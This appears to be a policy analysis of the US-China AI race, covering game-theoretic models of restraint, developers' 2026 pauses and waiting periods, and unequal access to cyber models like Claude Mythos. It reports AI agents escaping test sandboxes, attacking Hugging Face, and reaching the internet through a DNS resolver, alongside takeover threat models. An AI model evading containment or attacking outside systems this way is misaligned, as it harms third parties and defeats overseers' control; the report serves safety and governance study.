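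Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower joint racing to 1 because of risks to the winner as well as the loser, including AI takeover, misuse and a preventive war. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

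Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Racing alone is then worth the same as joint restraint. A state with any doubt about its rival still does better by racing, because racing is as good if the rival holds back and better if it does not. The case for restraint then depends on the extra benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research. If these raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4, the trust needed would fall to 50%. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, a certainty they consider unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

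Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a loss of control must be before self-interest favours a moratorium. In their model, a state can pause, which removes the risk, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, with the paper's uncertainty parameter at 0.1, the formulas imply these thresholds:

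| Cost of losing control (C) | Trust needed before a pause pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 9 | None: a pause pays even if the rival races |

The trust dilemma occurs when the cost of a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser would keep half the value of a safe victory, the lower limit falls to about 0.3, so making defeat less frightening can help as much as making catastrophe more frightening.

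When one state is ahead, the two may have different preferences about racing. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, where a state gains 0.15 by racing. At a cost of 2, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses. A Chinese government in the laggard's position would need some reason to stop other than proof of American restraint.

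Roussel and his co-authors chose the 15% after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Their pause is also milder than a ban, since one side still wins eventually, but safely. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. This evidence reveals little about what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a third, Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their paper is not fully independent support for it.

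In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) offer a different argument for the stag hunt. Many countries can use the same AI model without depriving each other of it, so they have more to gain by cooperating. This describes medical or commercial AI well, but it does not apply to military superiority, which a state can have only if its rival lacks it.

### The case for staying ahead

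The opposing case starts from that kind of rivalry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else, and that the survival of the free world depended on building it before China did. If he is right, waiting for a rival to prove its good faith could be fatal. A lead also gives the leader time for safety work, as Armstrong's model showed. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival facing certain defeat has the most reason to attack, so a lead long enough for that safety work could also start a war.

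Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) formalize the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They define a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but on the formula alone it is one only if ψ is above 1. If ψ is below 1, each state loses more from its own pause than it gains from its rival's, so both are better off racing.

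The formula has no term for a catastrophe, because the three economists assume that governments treat defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a distant one. Adding a cost c that all states bear if any of them races, as in the RAND model, can reverse the result. If a pause sets a state back by d units of capability, it should hold back once q is above d/c. When c is larger than d, the race becomes a trust dilemma. The two camps can therefore agree on the value of relative power but disagree about the remedy, because they disagree about how much weight governments give to a catastrophe.

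American officials have mostly emphasised the danger of falling behind. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). On 10 November he said the two countries should keep competing but work together to reduce risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue he described covers model testing and serious incidents, but it includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

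These statements fit either game, since holding back alone is the worst outcome in both. Other remarks suggest that the administration values the lead for its own sake. In May, Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September, President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But he may have assumed that China would not adopt similar guardrails, in which case his reluctance would also fit a lack of trust.

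### Whether China is racing toward AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, doubts that China is in this race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his 2025 finding that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment and resources shows China pursuing a race to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that goes further, calling the story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction". According to the passage, almost all the voices promoting the story are Western, many of them stand to gain from investment or looser regulation, and the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

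Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights, which is not what they would expect in a real race. Some of this evidence is ambiguous. A government seeking a decisive lead would have little reason to release open weights, but a company that is behind might release them to attract users. Travel was also becoming less free. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States.

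According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The roadmap is good evidence of Alibaba's ambitions but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's. Still, a government that is not racing today could later take over a company's project.

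China may also want to lead in something other than AGI. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. But this may be partly because its developers are short of the best chips, and it might change if they had more.

If China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues also believe, American policy could create the rival that the United States fears. In the trust dilemma at the start of this section, a Chinese government that thinks the United States is 40% likely to hold back does better by holding back too, but if American speeches lower that estimate to 30%, it does better by racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race rhetoric in 2018, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work to argue that even the narrative of a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

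### Evidence that would distinguish the two

Seeing both countries race would not show whether the race was forced or came from a lack of trust. If one government wants to win regardless, a rival that would prefer joint restraint will race too as soon as it realises this. Promises of restraint are also poor evidence. Even in the trust dilemma, a state that plans to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races too, so it has a reason to make a false promise of restraint.

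The most direct evidence would be how a government responds when its rival verifiably holds back. One country could delay a single large training run for a fixed period and let the other confirm the delay. A matching delay by the other country would point to a lack of trust. If it instead used the time to catch up, that would suggest a forced race, or a laggard like the one in the model by Roussel and his co-authors. One response would not be conclusive, because a government might reciprocate a small concession but exploit a large one. Repeating the exchange with longer delays would make it more informative.

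A leader's behaviour is easiest to interpret when its lead is long. With a lead of a few weeks, a government would hurry whether it feared being overtaken or wanted the lead for its own sake. With a secure lead of a year, a government that only feared being overtaken could slow down, so refusing to do so would suggest that it wanted the lead for its own sake. The six-month American lead measured in July falls between these cases, and the United States may doubt that its lead would last through a pause.

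A government's willingness to accept inspection is also evidence that it wants joint restraint. A government that wants restraint benefits from letting its rival see that it is holding back, while one that plans to race would prefer to inspect its rival and avoid inspection itself. Refusal is weaker evidence of a plan to race, since a government may refuse only because it fears that inspectors will steal its models.

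A serious accident would test how much weight each government gives to catastrophe. If both saw the same evidence that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, and each knew the other had drawn the same lesson, governments in a trust dilemma should become more willing to hold back. If they kept racing even with reliable proof of each other's restraint, it would probably be because they still valued winning more than they feared the danger.

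## Checking whether competition is changing safety decisions

Companies train the frontier models, so a race between states reduces safety mainly by changing developers' decisions about how long to test a model, whether to postpone a training run, and when to use a new system for their own research. The formal models assume that rivalry makes these decisions worse. One can check this assumption by looking at what company leaders and staff say, what the written rules require, and what developers do.

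A developer's statements are the weakest evidence of whether competition is changing its safety decisions, because an executive who blames competition may want an excuse, or a regulation that suits the company. Written rules are better evidence, although a company can rewrite its own. Conduct is the hardest to fake, but a pause alone doesn't show why the developer paused. In each case, one has to ask whether the developer would have decided differently if it had no rivals.

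### What leaders and staff say

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to control them. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

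The signatories, whom Fudenberg and Koh describe as computer scientists, all work for the competitors. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Because they see the competitive pressure in their jobs, the letter is better evidence about competition than a petition from academics would be. But none of the first 20 signatories listed works for a Chinese developer, so the letter is poor evidence of what happens inside Chinese companies. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Abraham and colleagues at RAND thought states would need common knowledge of the risks before they could hold back.

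Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he argued that researchers could now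 make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each developer with roughly the access of an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, with government help because the law may forbid some coordination between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in evaluators but made no such commitment to slow down. The plan reflects the competitive pressure Amodei describes, since a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead, whereas evaluators would barely delay it.

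The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the competitors, had already disagreed with it. The endorsements are weak evidence of willingness to slow down, because an executive who agrees to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others act. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards, but also wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

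A developer can sincerely fear a race and still take part in it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrated this with invented but plausible numbers. A company might believe that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By the company's own estimate, stopping alone would then make the world less safe. Two companies can each believe this about the other, though at most one of them can be right.

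### What outside experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, then see the spread of answers and each other's reasons before deciding whether to revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

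For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

If nothing changes, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With precautions, their estimate fell to 7%. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a proportionally smaller drop. The experts may therefore consider a race easier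 to moderate than the capabilities themselves, although they were not asked which precautions would work.

These numbers measure how much experts fear a race, not whether competition has already weakened a particular decision. The question also partly assumed that competition weakens safety, since the definition given to the experts described it as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Some of the experts had volunteered, 79% came from Europe or North America, and as few as 34 rated some of the risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not in the top five. The survey ended before the accidents of 2026, which might have changed the answers in either direction.

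### What the written rules require

Developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework for the first time. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards to a model it was preparing to release, which is some evidence that its rules still bind it under competition.

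A framework could also let a company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without one. The argument for this clause is that the safeguard achieves little once criminals can use the rival's model. The drawback is that the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. The clause would be direct written evidence that competition influences safety decisions, and its effect would depend on whether the company had to announce the change and whether it had to keep any minimum safeguards.

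Competition can also show in the difference between what a company requires of itself and what it thinks everyone should do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If Amodei thinks 60 days is the right minimum for the industry, the 46-day difference roughly measures how much extra delay Anthropic is unwilling to accept while its rivals accept none, though a company might also start with a short trial to learn how the rule works in practice.

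OpenAI tightened its rules after an accident. On 28 September, eight days after one of its agents escaped from a test environment, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration because each increase in capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

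On 29 September, President Trump and several AI companies turned some of these ideas into shared voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026.) Amodei notes that the Accord promotes steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know what standards to apply.

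A shared deadline removes one reason to cut corners, because no signatory falls behind another by hiring an auditor. It doesn't reduce the pressure from competitors outside the Accord, which include every foreign company, since all six signatories are American.

### What developers did in 2026

At least four times in 2026, a leading American developer slowed some part of its own work.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | Stated reason | Length |
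|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Training | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | To test a limit on recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model |

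The first pause followed the attack that alarmed Amodei. Thousands of OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds took part in the attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the swarm of agents on 20 July and stopped training later that month. The company revealed the pause only on 18 August, together with new security measures.

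Those measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task found that it could send queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped its most capable models again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the pause ended on 1 October, that frontier training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

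The pauses show that a leading developer will stop for days or weeks during a race when its controls have visibly failed. They show much less about the decisions that led to the failures. OpenAI may have resumed training in August before its sandbox was ready because rivals were close behind, or its engineers may have overlooked the DNS service and would have done so even without rivals.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is more informative because no accident forced it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very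 substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also a quarter of the six-month lead over China that CAISI measured in July. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic appears to be a leader using part of its lead for safety, as Armstrong's model predicts, but outsiders cannot tell what it would have done otherwise. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. An evaluator inside Anthropic could find out by comparing the delay with the schedule the company had drawn up before it decided to wait.

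### How much time the slowdown buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how long Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. In its model, the six-week delay of pretraining postpones them by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

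The number is small because, in the model, research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic's staff can still use existing AI models to write code, run experiments and improve their training methods, and the postponed run benefits from what they learn in the meantime. On the median estimate, the company makes up 39 or 40 of the 42 days. The result would therefore be small even if no rival took advantage of the delay, and it mainly shows the effect of slowing one stage of development while the others continue.

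Waiting periods have more effect because they apply again to every new AI model. Lifland's group looked at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
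|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

In this model, too, research continues during the wait because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the developer keeps using its best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, considers the most that waiting could achieve in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. If all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the model.

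Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. On these estimates, even the 60-day rule would gain only about four months if it bound every developer, and Lifland's group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model. The group thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, it concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. Amodei rarely mentions coordination with China in his second essay, and expects the right choices to make the risks very small.

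The forecasts have wide ranges, and all of them come from one group's model of how AI would speed up its own development. They also measure only the length of a delay, but its value depends on what people do with it. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its model's parameters much harder to steal, it has reduced a serious risk even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. And if six weeks without pretraining slows progress so little, fear of losing the race is a poor reason for developers to refuse such a pause.

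### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Doctorow and Horowitz, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Mandatory audits, evaluators and safety documentation cost a large developer a small share of its revenue, but may cost a new one more than it can raise. A rule that slows everyone equally also keeps followers from catching up.

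Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public and had had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf still agrees with Amodei about the danger, and says that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors' money is a recipe for the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Someone could share that objection and still want a slowdown, provided that governments set the pace.

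How much pacing protects a leader depends on the rule. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a developer that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then waits. A limit on absolute capability would work similarly and favour the followers, whereas equal speed limits would favour the leader. The model has no new entrants, so it leaves out the companies that audits and paperwork might keep out of the market.

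Self-interest is a reason to check whom the proposals would burden most, though it does not make them wrong. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would most burden the developers with the best new models, including Anthropic. His requirements for testing and embedded evaluators could be harder for small developers to meet, unless the law exempted companies below a certain size or the government paid for the evaluators.

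### Other causes of weak safety work

Even a monopolist might test too little, because much of the harm from its models would fall on others. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard. The experts they surveyed considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for preventing them. Liability or compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for more of the harm, which would improve safety even in an industry with only one company. An agreement between rivals to slow down would not solve this problem.

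Some safety work is weak because nobody knows how to do it better. OpenAI concedes that developers cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Amodei wrote that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If careful and careless companies have the same accidents, the most likely explanation is that the task is hard, although a shared race would also produce similar accidents by leaving every company too little time to solve the same problems.

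Poor management is another possible explanation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the July attack happened while the company was testing models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability to do harm. Such testing is reasonable if the sandbox contains the models. The September escape involved an ordinary network service that OpenAI had failed to restrict, even after a review meant to find such gaps. More time might have helped, but a better checklist might have helped too.

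Companies hold the records that would show whether a safety failure was caused by competition, profit, bad management or technical difficulty. An auditor could check whether managers shortened a test after a rival announced a release, whether staff asked for more time and did not get it, and whether the company used the extra weeks for safety work when a rival fell behind. If the test was equally short when no rival was close, that would suggest profit or bad management was the cause. If researchers had all the time they wanted and still could not find the fault, the cause would be technical.

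Several causes can operate at once, and competition can make the others worse. It puts a company that spends money on protecting other people at a disadvantage, and it leaves less time to work on a difficult problem. Saeri and colleagues add that it gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. A government that ended the race without changing who pays for accidents would fix only part of the problem.

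### When rivals compete on safety

Competition can also push developers towards caution. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and his second essay describes how Anthropic tries to encourage it. When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

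This testimony comes from an executive with an interest in the conclusion, and he does not name the practices that rivals copied. The events of autumn 2026 partly fit his account. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, the Accord promoted similar steps later that month, and by December five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. But the White House set the deadline, and OpenAI had just had two embarrassing escapes, so the other companies may have responded more to political pressure or the accidents than to Anthropic's example.

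Investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged that the measures would cost the company little. They might react differently to a delay long enough for a rival to take the lead.

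Amodei accepts that his "race to the top" strategy has a drawback. It works best for a company that is ahead, because rivals then have more reason to imitate its safety practices. But staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, which can leave every company less time to make those practices work.

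## Finding who is exposed by asymmetric deployment

Evenly matched competitors may cut corners to get ahead. Once one of them has a capability that others lack, people outside the leading company or country may also face attacks they cannot prepare for, even if the leader is careful.

"Asymmetric deployment" has no settled definition. Military writers call a strategy asymmetric when it avoids an opponent's strengths and attacks its weaknesses with different tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses "asymmetric proliferation" to mean a capability spreading through channels that are not equally open to everyone. The working definition given at the start is wider, because it also covers a rival's voluntary restraint and differences in rules between countries. A party is exposed if the asymmetry makes it more vulnerable to attack, accident or political pressure.

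### Five civilian forms

Outside the armed forces, whose use of AI raises separate problems, asymmetric deployment takes five main forms.

| Form | Who gains | Who is exposed | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited by nationality or partnership | Chosen organisations and their governments | Similar organisations outside the group | Months between the first partner's access and an outsider's |
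| One side holds back while another releases | The developer that releases, and its users | The developer that holds back, and defenders who rely on its models | Users switch to the rival's model, or only the rival's model accepts their work |
| Stricter rules in one jurisdiction | Firms that can sell or use AI sooner elsewhere | Local firms that must wait, and people elsewhere who lack the rules' protection | Different release dates, features or safeguards for the same model |
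| Unseen internal deployment | The developer | Anyone whose systems the model can reach | Often none until an accident or a disclosure |
| Open-weight release that nobody can recall | The publisher, and users who had no access before | Anyone whom a new user might attack | Published weights, and copies without safeguards |

When a developer limits access to a model that finds software flaws, outsiders cannot search their own systems with it. They still benefit when a chosen partner repairs software that everyone uses, but nobody repairs the programs that only they run. They are in most danger if attackers obtain a similar model before they do.

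Holding back can mean refusing certain requests as well as delaying a release. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried leading models from commercial providers, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the work with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the data private. The incident shows why a defender might want a second model that no provider controls. However, a single case cannot establish how often safeguards obstruct defenders, and the same refusals may stop many attackers.

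Strict rules can protect people in one country without protecting foreigners who use the same technology. China requires public AI services that could influence opinion to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. These duties do not cover the use of a Chinese model's weights abroad, so a European company that downloads them must do its own checks.

Internal deployment exposes people to a model they may not know exists. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the Hugging Face attack was IM1, a research model that the company used only internally. Hugging Face could not test its defences against IM1 beforehand. Regulators may not be much better prepared. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents broke into other companies' systems,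 but lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. If developers had to report when they first used a model internally, governments would get a warning before an accident happened.

Nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them, but not everyone can run a published model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 11 days after it opened access to its own hosted version, and recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. A national laboratory can meet that requirement much more easily than a small hospital. Price also affects who can use a model. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that a long simulated attack on a network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, leave out hardware and staff, and do not mean that the models are equally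 good at the task.

### Who could use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release it to the public. Fortune (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic argued that defenders had to start at once because these capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

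The early results explain why outsiders wanted access to Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, the model found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, and Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after a single round of testing. All Firefox users benefited from those repairs, including Europeans, but a German bank's own payment software, for example, got no such check.

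The UK's AI Security Institute could test Mythos, but EU bodies could not. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, who thought the reason might be that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, to reduce leaks and bureaucracy. He noted that the UK institute had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was still an "unknown quantity".

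The White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, partly because it thought that users might misuse the model and that the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. The US National Security Agency was already using Mythos. Anthropic chose the recipients and the White House opposed adding more, so the EU's own rules do not explain its exclusion.

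In late April, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly called on the EU to demand access to Mythos. It argued that without the model, European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had it. The European Central Bank held calls with the chief risk officers of euro-area banks and began collecting information on how they were preparing. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May but reached no agreement with Anthropic or Washington.

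Other European officials were less alarmed, or worried that access would come too quickly. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access could overwhelm banks' security incident teams. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, Hans de Vries, a former management board member of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, said that lacking Mythos was not a "doomsday". Companies were already repairing their software with less sophisticated models.

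OpenAI offered an alternative. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that by 11 May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, had written to the European Commission to offer a new cyber model. Schaefer identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and adds that the plan also covered businesses and national governments and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. The offer helped OpenAI's reputation in Europe and hurt Anthropic's, but it also reduced Europe's exposure, because a defender can use any model that is good enough for the job. Competition between two leading firms can therefore narrow a gap in access that either firm alone might leave open.

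On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements before receiving access. Financial News (2026), citing the Financial Times, named 14 of the countries, seven of them in the EU. Some organisations in France or Germany could therefore obtain Mythos before the EU's cybersecurity agency did.

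Japan had sought access to Mythos, a private company's model, through diplomacy with the US government. Officials from Japan's three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 12 May, and the American side said it would consider their request positively, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Three weeks later, Japan's finance minister confirmed that the government and several financial institutions were among the new recipients, as *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reported.

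In South Korea, Reuters reported that the state's internet security agency had joined, and Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were also said to be included. India got less access. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* put the number of Indian organisations below ten and noted that the country's large IT services companies were not among them. Indian banks also faced a domestic restriction, according to the headline of Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears*. The Financial Times did not include Singapore in the 14 countries it named, but Anthropic spoke of more than 15, so Singapore may still have had access.

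### The June export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier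 model.

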